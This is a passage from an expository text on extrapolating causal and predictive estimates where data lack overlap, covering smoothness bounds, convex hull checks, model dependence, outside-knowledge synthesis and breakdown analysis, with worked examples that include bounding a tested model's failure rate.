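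Pfister and Bühlmann accept that nobody can check the assumption on inputs without data, so they tested it indirectly by hiding part of two datasets. One relates the dry mass of a tree's foliage to the area of its crown, and the other relates the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, to measurements of their shells. They sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, divided it into eight ranges, and predicted each range from the other seven, using intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. On some of the hidden ranges, the intervals from standard methods contained less than 80% of outcomes. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were sometimes too wide.

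This is encouraging, but six of the eight hidden ranges in each dataset lay between ranges that remained in the training data, so only the two at the ends tested extrapolation beyond it. Both datasets also describe growth, which suits the assumption of gradual change unusually well.

### Confidence intervals that allow for bias

Sampling error complicates all these bounds. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for their bounds to future work because the estimates converge too slowly for the standard methods. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, Armstrong and Kolesár (2017) avoid this problem by starting from an estimate and working out how wrong it could be. They still assume exchangeability, but not overlap.

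Their estimates are weighted sums of the recorded outcomes. An estimate of this kind is biased if it compares treated people with untreated people who are not quite like them, and smoothness limits the size of the bias. To find the limit, they search for the function with Lipschitz constant L that would make the estimate most misleading. The 95% confidence interval is then

estimate ± cv(b) · s,

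where s is the standard error, b is the largest possible bias divided by s, and cv(b) is a multiplier that depends on b. With no bias, cv(0) is the usual 1.96. Once b is above about 1.5, cv(b) is almost exactly b + 1.645. The smaller number replaces 1.96 for the same reason as in Imbens and Manski's intervals: the bias can't be at both of its extremes at once.

Suppose a study estimates an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, and the bias could be as large as 0.03. The conventional interval is [0.061, 0.139]. Here b is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, so the multiplier is about 3.145 and the interval becomes [0.037, 0.163]. If a sample 100 times as large leaves the possible bias unchanged, the conventional interval shrinks to 0.10 ± 0.004, while the new one shrinks only to 0.10 ± 0.033. As the sample grows, an interval built this way converges to the range of values consistent with the data and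 the smoothness assumption.

The value of L also determines the best weights. If L is very large, only the closest comparison is trustworthy, so the best estimate matches each person with the most similar person in the other group. As L approaches zero, everyone becomes comparable, and the best estimate approaches the difference between the groups' means. At intermediate values, people with many good matches are matched with more of them. Armstrong and Kolesár applied the method to the job-training programme that LaLonde studied, and the allowance for bias made up a substantial part of the interval's width. They also prove that an analyst can't gain much by estimating L from the same data, because any method that did so would produce intervals that are too narrow for some functions the assumption allows. They recommend reporting results for a range of values of L.

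### Reducing one pesticide in a mixture

Smoothness can also apply to the treatment itself. Koo and colleagues study policies that shift continuous exposures, such as cutting everyone's exposure to a pesticide by 10%. If a person's new combination of exposures and characteristics falls outside the region with adequate data, the outcome there can differ from the outcome at a point inside the region by at most L times the distance between the two points.

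They bound the outcome for each unsupported combination using a single comparison point. Intersecting the bounds from every point would usually give a narrower range, but it would make valid confidence intervals hard to construct. The nearest point gives the narrowest bounds of any single point, but it lies on the boundary of the supported region, where estimation is unstable, so they use a point slightly further inside.

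In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time in every setting. A standard method that assumes overlap did so between 59% and 97% of the time, doing worst where the most combinations were unsupported. Intervals calculated after trimming contained the effect in the original population in 37% of samples at n = 500 but only 5% at n = 5,000, because they narrowed around the effect in the trimmed population as the sample grew. Setting L to half its correct value left coverage at 97%, and setting it to a quarter reduced coverage to 93%, which gives some reassurance about moderate errors in L.

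The study follows 259 women in California's Salinas Valley to examine whether less pesticide use near their homes would lower their risk of hypertension. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes are strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.70 and 0.88. If all seven exposures fall by 20%, at least 97% of the women's new combinations of exposures still resemble ones in the data. If only neonicotinoids fall, a quarter of the new combinations no longer resemble any in the data after a 5% cut, and nearly half no longer do after a 20% cut.

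The main analysis sets L at 0.15, which allows the risk to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of change in one variable. The bounds and the standard method agree closely for the cut in all seven classes, where neither shows a clear effect, but they disagree for the cut in neonicotinoids alone. There, the standard method shows a lower risk of hypertension for cuts of 8% to 20%, the largest considered. The interval from the bounds contains zero for every cut of 12% or more, so the apparent benefit of large cuts depends on predictions for combinations that rarely occur.

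For small cuts, the two intervals disagree in the opposite direction. The interval from the bounds excludes zero for cuts of 4% to 7%, while the standard interval does not. The interval from the bounds then includes zero from 8% to 10% and excludes it again at 11%. No biological mechanism would produce this pattern, which probably arises because one end of the interval is close to zero throughout this range. The results for small cuts are therefore poor evidence of a benefit.

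The study adjusts only for the mothers' age and education, and Koo and colleagues think some confounding probably remains. They also used the same 259 women to define the region and to estimate the effects, although their theory requires separating the two tasks. Doing so made the intervals several times wider.

### Changing a risk-assessment rule

Many public bodies make decisions by a fixed formula, which rules out overlap completely. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a formula that scores people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to help judges decide whether to release them. It adds up points for factors such as a pending charge or an earlier violent conviction, and flags anyone with 4 or more points as at elevated risk of a new violent offence. A field experiment covering 1,891 cases randomized whether the judge saw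 the results, but it did not randomize the formula itself, so nobody with 4 or more points ever went unflagged.

Suppose that 6% of unflagged people with 3 points commit a new violent offence, and that the rate among unflagged people changes by at most 2 percentage points for each one-point difference in score. Suppose also that the rate among people with 4 points, who are all flagged, is known to be 6%. Without the flag, their rate would be between 4% and 8%, so removing it from 100 of them would lead to at most two more offences. Even in that worst case, removing the flag is an improvement if one offence does less than 50 times the harm of one unnecessary flag.

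Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to choose a treatment rule. They pick the one with the best worst-case result from a set that always includes the existing rule. The existing rule's performance is known, so the chosen rule can't do worse if the smoothness assumption holds and the sample is large. In a simulated example, the existing rule treated people at level 10 or above. The chosen rule extended treatment down to level 4 and raised the average outcome by 2.5%. Treating everyone, which was the best option, would have raised it by 4.2%.

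In the Dane County data, the method could safely classify more people as lower risk if the harm of a new violent offence was given a low enough weight. With a high weight, it kept the existing rule. It also left the cash bail recommendation unchanged, because the data were too noisy to support any alternative. These results are cautious by design, and they don't show whether the existing rule is good.

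Their approach is less suitable for estimating how well a single rule performs. To guarantee safety, it replaces the fitted function with a confidence band that holds for every kind of case at once. On the yeast data, Khan and colleagues found that this made the intervals about 50% wider than their own.

### Outcomes that move in one direction

An analyst may know whether an outcome rises or falls but not how fast. For instance, average risk should not fall as a good risk score rises. Khan and colleagues show how this assumption, called monotonicity, gives bounds without requiring a value for L. The mean for an uncovered case is at least the highest mean among covered cases with lower scores, and at most the lowest mean among covered cases with higher scores.

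Suppose covered patients with scores of 3 and 6 have risks of 0.10 and 0.25. Under monotonicity, patients with scores of 4 or 5 must have risks between 0.10 and 0.25. For a score of 8, which is beyond the data, monotonicity implies only that the risk is at least 0.25. The assumption therefore works well for gaps inside the data, but beyond the data it bounds the risk on only one side.

Adding a Lipschitz limit to monotonicity gives an upper bound as well as a lower one. If the risk can rise by at most 0.06 per point, the risk at a score of 8 is between 0.25 and 0.37. With several characteristics, however, the simple formula no longer gives the tightest bounds. Suppose that risk rises with both age and blood pressure. A much older patient with the same blood pressure as a covered one has at least the same risk. If a third patient is as old as the second but has slightly lower blood pressure,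 monotonicity can't compare the third patient directly with the covered one. But the third patient is close to the second, so the Lipschitz limit makes the lower bound on their risk nearly as high. This bound is tighter than the one from comparing the third patient directly with the covered one, and the analyst has to solve the full program to find it. Armstrong and Kolesár show how to compute confidence intervals under the two assumptions together.

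### The bounds for a tested model at L = 0.5

In the running example, each uncovered input is at distance 0.2 from the nearest tested input, where the failure rate is 0.02. With L = 0.5, the failure rate on an uncovered input is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12. The same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.08, which is replaced by 0 because a failure rate can't be negative. The overall failure rate θ = 0.018 + 0.1m therefore lies in [0.018, 0.030], compared with [0.018, 0.118] in the worst case.

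Assuming that m is within 0.1 of the tested rate gives this same interval, because every uncovered input is at the same distance. If the distances varied, the Lipschitz limit would be tighter for near inputs and looser for far ones. For other values of L, the upper bound is 0.020 + 0.02L, until it reaches the worst case of 0.118 at L = 4.9. The value of L depends on how distance is measured, since halving every distance would double the L that describes the same behaviour.

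More information about the tested inputs could narrow the interval. If each uncovered input also had a tested input with a failure rate of 0 at distance 0.22, farther away than its nearest tested input, the upper limit on m would fall from 0.12 to 0.11. Even without that extra input, the interval would narrow if failures could only become more common with distance from the tested inputs. In that case, m would be at least 0.02 and θ would lie in [0.020, 0.030].

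Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption could be much stronger here. If the model failed at a rate of 0.02 on every kind of tested input, all the observed slopes would be zero. The assumption would then set both m and θ at 0.02 with no uncertainty, which would return the developer to the original point estimate.

### Thresholds and abrupt switches

Many outcomes do not change gradually. Suppose the model in the running example can process only a certain number of words and ignores the rest. It might fail on 2% of requests below this limit and on every request above it. If the limit lies just beyond the longest tested input, the developer would see no sign of it in the test results, but m is 1 and θ is 0.118, far above the supposed upper bound of 0.030.

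Analysts often know where the outcome might jump and can treat the two sides separately. Koo and colleagues allow a different limit, L, on how fast the outcome can change for each category of a variable such as education, and compare people only with others in the same category. A jump caused by a change in treatment is also not a problem if the analyst models each treatment separately. In Dane County, the offence rate could jump at 4 points because the flag changes what judges do. This would not violate the assumption, because Ben-Michael and colleagues apply it to flagged and unflagged people separately. But if no case on the far side of a jump is covered, separating the two sides leaves only worst-case bounds there.

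The assumption concerns the average outcome, which can change gradually even when each individual's outcome changes abruptly. For example, each patient might tolerate a drug up to some dose and react badly above it. If these limits are spread evenly over a range of 10 mg, the share of patients who react rises by only 10 percentage points per mg. The average does change abruptly when every case has the same threshold, as with requests to a model that has a fixed limit on input length.

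Analysts can also allow faster change over short distances, for example by limiting the difference in outcomes to L times the square root of the distance. With L = 0.5 in the running example, this raises the upper bound on θ from 0.030 to about 0.042. Conditions of this type, known as Hölder continuity, allow steep slopes but still rule out jumps. Khan and colleagues write that their shortcut fails under these conditions, but that seems to be wrong for powers of distance between 0 and 1, because the triangle inequality holds for those too.

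Overlap often fails where the outcome is most likely to change abruptly. For example, doctors withhold penicillin from patients with a known allergy because they expect them to respond differently, even from patients of similar age and health. Khan and colleagues accept that the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no data. The assumption that the outcome changes gradually is easier to defend when the data stop for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as when a trial's funding rules exclude patients over 75.

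## Extrapolating with a parametric or mechanistic model

Smoothness bounds widen with distance from the data, so they rule out very little for distant cases. Scientists nevertheless make accurate predictions far outside their data. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and then calculating how much energy a rocket needs to reach space. Replacing that calculation with an interval that widened with altitude would discard good information.

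The calculation works because physicists know how gravity depends on distance. Laboratory measurements alone would not have been enough, because gravity weakens by only about three parts in a million between the floor and ten metres above it. An analyst could fit the measurements almost perfectly by assuming that gravity is the same at every height. Under that assumption, lifting a kilogram to a height of one Earth radius would take about 63 megajoules instead of 31, and no rocket could escape the Earth.

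Pfister and Bühlmann contrast the rocket with applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants, where the mechanism is only partly understood. In such cases, analysts often assume that a formula, such as a straight line, holds for everyone. They can also restrict the structure of the outcome without fixing its shape, for instance by assuming that two drugs never interact, or use knowledge of the mechanism from outside the dataset. Each approach can produce a single number for unobserved cases, but the reasons for believing it differ greatly.

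### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose a study records the risk of a complication among patients aged 50 to 70, and an analyst wants to know the risk at age 90. Let t = (age − 50)/20. The table compares a straight line, 0.10 + 0.10t, with two quadratics, 0.105 + 0.06t + 0.04t² and 0.095 + 0.14t − 0.04t².

| Age | Straight line | Quadratic curving up | Quadratic curving down |
|---|---|---|---|
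| 50 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 60 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.155 |
| 70 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.195 |
| 80 | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.215 |
| 90 | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.215 |

Between ages 50 and 70, neither quadratic is more than half a percentage point from the line. Even with 1,000 patients at each year of age, a standard test would fail to detect the curvature about three times in four. At 90, the predictions range from 0.215 to 0.385. An analyst who fitted the line to this many patients would report a 95% confidence interval at 90 of roughly 0.28 to 0.32, which excludes both quadratics because it accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

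King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this problem model dependence. They measure it by the difference between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. Let g₁ and g₂ be the models, x the target and x\* a point in the data where they nearly agree. If the models have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, then

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₁(x\*)| + |g₁(x\*) − g₂(x\*)| + |g₂(x\*) − g₂(x)|

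≤ (L₁ + L₂) · dist(x, x\*) + |g₁(x\*) − g₂(x\*)|.

The last term is close to zero, so the possible disagreement grows in proportion to the distance from the data. For the line and the upward curve, the steepest slopes between 70 and 90 are 0.005 and 0.011 per year. With x\* at age 70, the limit at age 90 is 0.016 × 20 + 0.005 = 0.325, while the actual gap is 0.085. The theorem gives only the largest possible disagreement, and two particular models may happen to agree far from the data. Similar answers from several models are therefore not very reassuring, especially since, as King and Zeng point out, analysts tend to try convenient variations such as different control variables with the same functional form.

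With more patients aged 50 to 70, analysts could eventually detect any curvature in that range, but they would not learn what happens after 70. The risk could follow the line exactly up to 70 and then rise steeply, and the data would look the same. Good fit at 50 to 70 is evidence about 90-year-olds only if the same formula governs both groups, which is the assumption in doubt. King and Zeng note that analysts write down functional forms for every value of x but can verify them only in or near the data.

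### The convex hull test

King and Zeng also propose checking, before fitting any model, whether the point of prediction lies inside the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest convex set that contains the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. If the recorded values are 0, 1 and 3, a prediction at 2 is an interpolation and a prediction at 4 is an extrapolation. With two variables, the hull is a polygon around the data.

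A case can lie outside the hull even if each of its characteristics is within the observed range. Suppose a study includes two 40-year-olds with blood pressures of 110 and 130, and two 70-year-olds with blood pressures of 140 and 160. A new patient is 45 and has a blood pressure of 155, so both values are within range. The patient is in the hull only if some weighted average of the four recorded patients, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, matches both values. An average age of 45 requires five-sixths of the weight to be on the 40-year-olds. The average blood pressure then can't exceed (5/6) × 130 + (1/6) × 160 = 135, so the patient is outside the hull. Finding such weights is a linear program, which a computer can solve in seconds even with many variables.

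King and Zeng applied the test to 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, from a dataset on state failure. They asked what would have happened if every full democracy had been an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of these hypothetical cases were inside the hull, including 53% of those based on democracies and 18% of those based on autocracies. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data include autocracies that resembled it in other ways, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was not. The test doesn't use the outcome, so the same warning applies to any study of democracy's effects with similar data and control variables.

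Fitting a propensity score is a less reliable way to find such gaps. As Zivich and colleagues note, a logistic regression can't return a probability of exactly zero, so it gives a positive score even to people who could never receive the treatment.

Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected in 2008 that the hull test is too conservative. They would count a prediction as an extrapolation only if the population could not have produced such a case. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that if the observed values 0, 1 and 3 came from a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero up, a prediction at 200 would not be an extrapolation by that definition. They also quote Mark Twain's calculation that, because the lower Mississippi was getting 1.3 miles shorter each year, it had been 1.3 million miles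 long a million years earlier.

The reply is convincing about 200, but the objection is partly right near the boundary, because a case just outside the hull can be closer to the data than a case in an empty region inside it. King and Zeng accept this and recommend measuring distances to the data as well.

Some researchers don't extrapolate to cases that fail this kind of check. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* cites King and Zeng to explain why it leaves out the sickest sepsis patients.

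### Extending a trend with a spline

Extrapolation is sometimes necessary. In *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap*, Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) study whether natural gas compressor stations increase deaths from thyroid cancer and leukaemia, using data on 978 counties in the American Midwest. Because a regulator needs the effect across the whole population, the researchers extrapolate, but only where overlap fails.

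The method first finds the range of propensity scores that contains enough counties both with and without stations. Within that range, a flexible model made of many decision trees estimates the effect in each county. The method then fits a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, to those estimates and extends it to the remaining counties. The paper recommends restricted cubic splines, which continue as straight lines beyond their outermost joins. The method therefore assumes that trends in the effect continue where overlap fails.

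Nethery and colleagues also increase the uncertainty with distance from the overlap region. For each 0.1 that a county's propensity score lies outside the region, the variance of its predicted effect rises by the range of the estimated effects inside the region. This choice worked well in their simulations, but it makes the added uncertainty depend on the outcome's units. Variance is in squared units and the range is not, so measuring an outcome in cents instead of dollars would make the added uncertainty relatively smaller.

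The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 1,000 simulated datasets per setting.

| Region without overlap | Spline method, correct propensity scores | Trees alone, correct scores | Spline method, misspecified scores | Trees alone, misspecified scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 99% | 62% | 12% |
| Medium | 100% | 89% | 55% | 4% |
| Large | 100% | 71% | 35% | 1% |

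The spline method did better than the trees alone in every setting, but its intervals were still much too narrow when the scores were misspecified. The two sets of simulations used different outcome curves, so misspecification may not explain the whole difference.

Nethery and colleagues assume that every county could in principle have had a station, so their method applies to practical violations of overlap, not structural ones.

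### Restrictions on structure

Other assumptions don't specify the shape of the curve but restrict how causes combine. Suppose that 1% of patients have a side effect with neither of two drugs, 3% with drug A alone and 4% with drug B alone, and that nobody has taken both. If the drugs' effects add up, A contributes 2 percentage points and B contributes 3, so the risk with both is 6%. If the effects multiply, A triples the risk and B quadruples it, so the risk with both is 12%. Both models fit the three observed rates exactly, so the data can't show which is right, though a pharmacologist who knows how the drugs act might be able to choose between them.

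Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, instead use the random variation among observed cases. Most regression models add noise after applying a function:

Y = g(X) + η.

Outcomes at X = 10 then give information about g(10) but not about g at any other point. Engression assumes that the noise enters before the function:

Y = g(X + η).

For example, patients prescribed the same dose of a drug may absorb different amounts. Let g be increasing, and let η follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 mg. About 84% of patients have an η below 2 mg, so the 84th percentile of outcomes at a dose of 10 mg is g(12). This is also the median outcome at 12 mg, so the analyst can learn that median even if nobody received that dose. More noise allows extrapolation further beyond the observed doses, although noise usually makes estimation harder. *Progression* (2024) notes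 that if the noise is unbounded, the distribution of outcomes at a single dose determines g everywhere.

In practice, few patients provide information about doses far from the one prescribed. Learning g(18) from patients prescribed 10 mg depends on those whose η is at least four standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 32,000. The analyst also has to be right about where the noise enters. If outcomes differ because the laboratory measures them inaccurately, the 84th percentile at 10 mg does not estimate the outcome at 12 mg. If some patients received 12 mg, the analyst can compare their median outcome with the 84th percentile at 10 mg, but this checks the assumption only at doses that patients received.

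### Which assumptions are strong enough

*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a restriction identifies an average effect. The result that assumes exchangeability but not overlap requires one region where people have a reasonable chance of being treated and another, which need not intersect the first, where they have a reasonable chance of going untreated. The analyst also specifies a class of possible distributions of characteristics and outcomes.

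Cai and colleagues prove that the cases the data cover determine the overall mean if and only if no two distributions in the class have the same mix of characteristics and agree on those cases but have different overall means. If such a pair existed, the data would look the same under either distribution, so no method could identify the mean.

Cai and colleagues apply it to regression discontinuity designs, in which a cutoff determines who gets the treatment. Suppose every student who scores above a cutoff wins a scholarship. Researchers usually compare students just above the cutoff with students just below it, which gives the effect at the cutoff. The average effect for all students also depends on how low scorers would do with a scholarship and how high scorers would do without one. They write that earlier work could identify this average only under strong linearity assumptions, and prove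 that it can be identified if the mean outcomes are polynomials in the score. Two polynomials that agree over an interval must agree everywhere, because their difference is also a polynomial, and a polynomial has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere.

Let scores s be spread evenly from −1 to 1, with the cutoff at 0. Suppose the mean outcome is 2 + s without a scholarship and 3 + s + 0.9s² with one. The effect is 1 at the cutoff and 1.3 on average. Now suppose the 0.9s² term applies only above the cutoff. The observed data would be the same, and the scholarship curve would still have no jump or kink at the cutoff, but the average effect would be 1.15. The polynomial assumption excludes this possibility.

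Identification also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If two polynomials differ by at most 0.01 for scores between 0 and 1, they can still differ at a score of −1 by as much as 0.17 if they are quadratic, 0.99 if cubic and 5.77 if quartic. In Cai and colleagues' general guarantee, halving the error takes at least 16 times as much data. The data also offer little protection against choosing the wrong class. Polynomials can approximate any continuous curve as closely as we like over a limited range, so without a limit on the degree, no finite dataset could contradict the assumption that the curve is a polynomial.

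### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, use a statistical model where they have data and a simulation model, built from other evidence, where they don't. Their example is a trial of text messages that offered either home testing kits for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a walk-in clinic. They removed all the women from the trial data, then estimated the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients are women. Among men in the trial, 53% of those offered kits got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered a clinic visit.

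The simulation model adjusts the men's results to predict the women's. The rough figures below come from applying several such adjustments to the men's raw rates, ignoring age.

| Assumption about women | Increase in testing at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Any response is possible | −44 to 71 percentage points |
| They respond as men do | 32 points |
| Accurate outside information | 23 points |
| The same information with its signs reversed | 41 points |

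The worst-case bounds in the top row are a special case of the method, in which the simulation model predicts that all the women get tested or that none do. Accurate information corrects the estimate, but inaccurate information makes it worse. The accurate information in this example came from the women Zivich and colleagues had removed, so the example shows that the calculation works, not that researchers can usually find information this accurate.

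Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, extend the method to continuous covariates. They express the outcome beyond the data as the statistical model's prediction plus a correction. Extrapolating the fitted model amounts to being certain that the correction is zero. An analyst who considers outside knowledge too weak to use should therefore be at least as reluctant to extrapolate without it.

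They test this with simulated HIV trials that enrolled only patients with 300 or fewer CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per cubic millimetre of blood. Within that range, a straight line described the benefit of treatment correctly. The extrapolated 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 95% of simulations when the benefit followed the same line above 300, but in only 7% when it levelled off. Allowing for a wide range of corrections, centred on zero, raised the 7% to 95% but made the intervals 2.6 times as wide.

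Their real example asks how much a two-drug HIV treatment would raise CD4 counts after 20 weeks, compared with one drug. The trial data cover 71% of the women in the target population, for whom the estimated gain is 78 cells. Another 20% had lower starting counts than anyone in the trial data, and 9% had higher ones. Using earlier drug studies, Zivich and colleagues assume that the average effect lies between −20 and 150 in the low group and between −20 and 100 in the high group. The overall effect is then between

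0.71 × 78 + 0.29 × (−20) ≈ 50

and

0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94.

Allowing for sampling error, the interval runs from 23 to 120. Extrapolating the statistical model gives an estimate of 51 and an interval from −47 to 150, which leaves open whether the second drug helps at all. The narrower result depends on limits that Zivich and colleagues chose partly by judgement, but a doctor can dispute a limit of −20 cells much more easily than the shape of a fitted curve beyond its data.

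### Testing a mechanism in other settings

King and Zeng say their warning does not apply when theory or earlier evidence narrows the possible models to one. A mechanism can meet this condition because researchers can test it in settings unlike the original dataset. For example, physicists checked the law of gravity against the orbits of the Moon and planets long before anyone launched a rocket. Researchers can also study a mechanism in parts. One study might measure how a vaccine changes antibody levels, and another how antibody levels affect the risk of infection. Together, the studies could support a prediction for people whom no vaccine trial enrolled.

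Even after these tests, researchers must still assume that the mechanism works the same way in the new setting and that nothing else becomes important there. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. Newborns clear some drugs much more slowly than their weight would suggest, because their liver enzymes are immature, so a model that only scales an adult dose by weight can be dangerously wrong. Enrolling more adults in the original trial would not have revealed this problem. Successful tests in varied settings make such errors less likely, especially when those settings differ from the original in the same ways as the new one.

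### A single number for the tested model

In the running example, the simplest extrapolation is to assume that the failure rate stays at 0.02 on the uncovered inputs, which gives the developer's original estimate of θ = 0.02. The estimate is a single value rather than a range because, under this assumption, the only uncertainty is a negligible sampling error.

Suppose instead that the failure rate doubles with every 0.1 of distance from the tested inputs. The uncovered inputs are at distance 0.2, so m = 0.08 and θ = 0.026. Every tested input is at distance zero from the tested set, so both formulas fit the test results perfectly.

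Outside evidence could justify a range for m. If an earlier model failed on similar uncovered inputs at one to three times its rate on the nearest tested ones, and the developer expects the new model to do the same, m lies between 0.02 and 0.06 and θ between 0.020 and 0.024. Knowing the mechanism could also justify dropping the constant form. A developer who knew about the word limit in the earlier example could predict the failures above it without extra tests.

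## How strong an assumption a conclusion needs, and whether data can support it

In the running example, the overall failure rate θ came out at 0.020, 0.026, at most 0.030 or at most 0.118, depending on what the developer assumed about the uncovered inputs. The tests fit all these assumptions equally well. Advocates of sensitivity analysis argue that the developer should report the conclusion at every strength of the assumption instead of committing to one. They argue that the developer should also report the breakdown point, the weakest form of the assumption under which the conclusion still holds.

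Khan and colleagues recommend this approach for the Lipschitz constant L. In their news example, a site might want to adopt a new rule for choosing articles only if at least 4.5% of visitors would click. For the rule with a cutoff of 0.30, the bounds guarantee this as long as L is at most 0.5. The site's managers can then use past data and their knowledge of the users to debate whether click rates could change faster than that.

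### Working backwards from a claim

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the model fails on at most 5% of requests. Since θ = 0.018 + 0.1m, the claim holds if m, the mean failure rate on uncovered inputs, is at most 0.32. Under the Lipschitz assumption, m can't exceed 0.02 + 0.2L, so the claim holds if L is at most 1.5.

| Claim about θ | Largest m allowed | Multiple of the tested rate | Largest L allowed |
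|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.03 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.32 | 16 | 1.5 |
| At most 0.08 (the older model's rate) | 0.62 | 31 | 3.0 |
| At most 0.118 | 1 | 50 | any |

The developer should report the limit on m as well as the limit on L, because L depends on the units of distance and on the form of the assumption. For instance, if the failure rate grows exponentially, it would have to double with every 0.05 of distance to reach 0.32. That sounds different from a slope of 1.5, but the claim fails at the same m.

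The developer may also be unsure what share s of future requests the tests don't cover. The upper bound on θ is then 0.02 + 0.2sL, so the 5% claim holds whenever s × L is at most 0.15. Economists call this boundary a breakdown frontier. If 5% of requests are uncovered, L can be as high as 3, but if 20% are, it can be only 0.75. The claim needs no assumption about L if less than about 3% of requests are uncovered.

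A breakdown point is the size of the violation that would overturn a claim, not the probability of such a violation. A sixteenfold increase in the failure rate may sound unlikely, but the earlier model that ignored everything beyond a word limit failed on every request longer than that limit. The developer should also choose the claim before doing the calculation, since anyone who sees the table first can pick a claim that looks robust.

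### Why analyses of hidden confounding don't cover missing overlap

Most sensitivity analyses concern exchangeability rather than overlap. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) gives the usual reason for doing them, which is that researchers cannot test the exchangeability assumption about who joins a trial, so they should explore how their conclusions change as violations get worse.

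In a famous early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether an unrecorded trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference.

Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity model assumes that two people with the same recorded characteristics differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. The analyst raises Γ from 1 until the conclusion fails. Zhiqiang Tan's model assumes that a person's odds of treatment would change by at most a factor of Λ if the analyst also knew that person's potential outcome. Suppose that Λ is 1.5 and that 60% of treated patients with certain recorded characteristics recover. Among untreated patients with the same characteristics, the chance of recovering with treatment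 is then at least 0.6/1.5 = 0.40. Their chance of not recovering with treatment is at least 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.27, so their chance of recovering is at most 0.73.

Both models start from treated patients, so where the propensity score is zero, there is no recovery rate to adjust, and multiplying odds of zero by Λ still gives zero. A study's conclusion could therefore hold under a large Γ among patients with overlap and still depend entirely on patients without it. Susmann and colleagues cite many sensitivity models for hidden confounding but find far fewer proposals for missing overlap. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, adds that recording more characteristics can reduce confounding but can't repair missing overlap.

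### Methadone for patients outside the trial

Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, study a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, in which 74% of patients given methadone completed treatment, compared with 46% of those given buprenorphine. They want to know the effect among 166,270 people in a 2021 record of US treatment admissions. The trial excluded pregnant women and anyone under 18, who make up 2% of these people. Another 8% belong to groups that the trial barely covered, such as Black people aged 55 to 64 who neither inject drugs nor depend on other substances. Among the remaining 90%, methadone raises the completion rate by an estimated 24.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.3 to 31.1.

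Lu and Basu assume that the effects in the excluded and barely covered groups are k₁ and k₂ times as large, so the overall effect is

(0.02k₁ + 0.08k₂ + 0.90) × 24.9 percentage points.

They vary both multipliers from −4 to 4. Even when both are −4, the overall effect is about 12.5 points and significantly above zero, so they call the finding robust.

The finding is robust, but it could hardly have failed this test, because the sum in brackets stays positive whenever both multipliers are above −9, whatever the size of the estimated effect. Lu and Basu also chose the 90% share themselves. If the estimated effect had been only 2 points, a multiplier of −4 would have allowed for a harm of only 8 points in the other groups, when the true harm could have been 50.

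The size of the effect is a better argument. Multiplying 24.9 by −4 gives about −100 points, the effect if everyone in the other groups completed treatment on buprenorphine and nobody did on methadone. Even in that worst case, methadone has the higher overall completion rate. If the effect in the well-covered group were only 18.3 points, the worst case would still leave an overall gain of about 6.5 points. The conclusion requires no assumption about the other 10%, but it does require exchangeability between trial participants and similar people outside the trial.

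### Cash grants in Uganda

Huang describes missing overlap with two numbers. The first, p, is the share of the target population with no counterpart in the experiment. The second, R², is the share of the variation in individual effects that membership of this group explains. If effects vary equally within the missing and covered groups, the size of the bias is

σ · √(p/(1 − p) · R²/(1 − R²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual effects in the experiment, reweighted to resemble the target population. Nobody observes individual effects, so Huang uses the largest σ that the data allow. The overlap robustness value is the common value of p and R² at which the bias would cancel the estimated effect.

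Huang applies this to an experiment that gave grants to young adults in northern Uganda whose applications passed a screening. Huang reweights the sample to represent the region's population and estimates that the grants raise vocational training by 207 hours and earnings by 7,220 shillings. The robustness values are 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings.

A value of 0.37 is easier to judge as an effect on people. If 37% of the population has no counterpart in the experiment, the overall effect on training is zero only if the grants reduce those people's training by about 350 hours each, but the control group trained for only about 45 hours on average. If the missing people would have trained about as much as the control group without a grant, they would have to make up more than 80% of the population to cancel the gain. For earnings, the standard error of 7,140 shillings is almost as large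 as the estimate, so the effect is uncertain even before we consider missing overlap.

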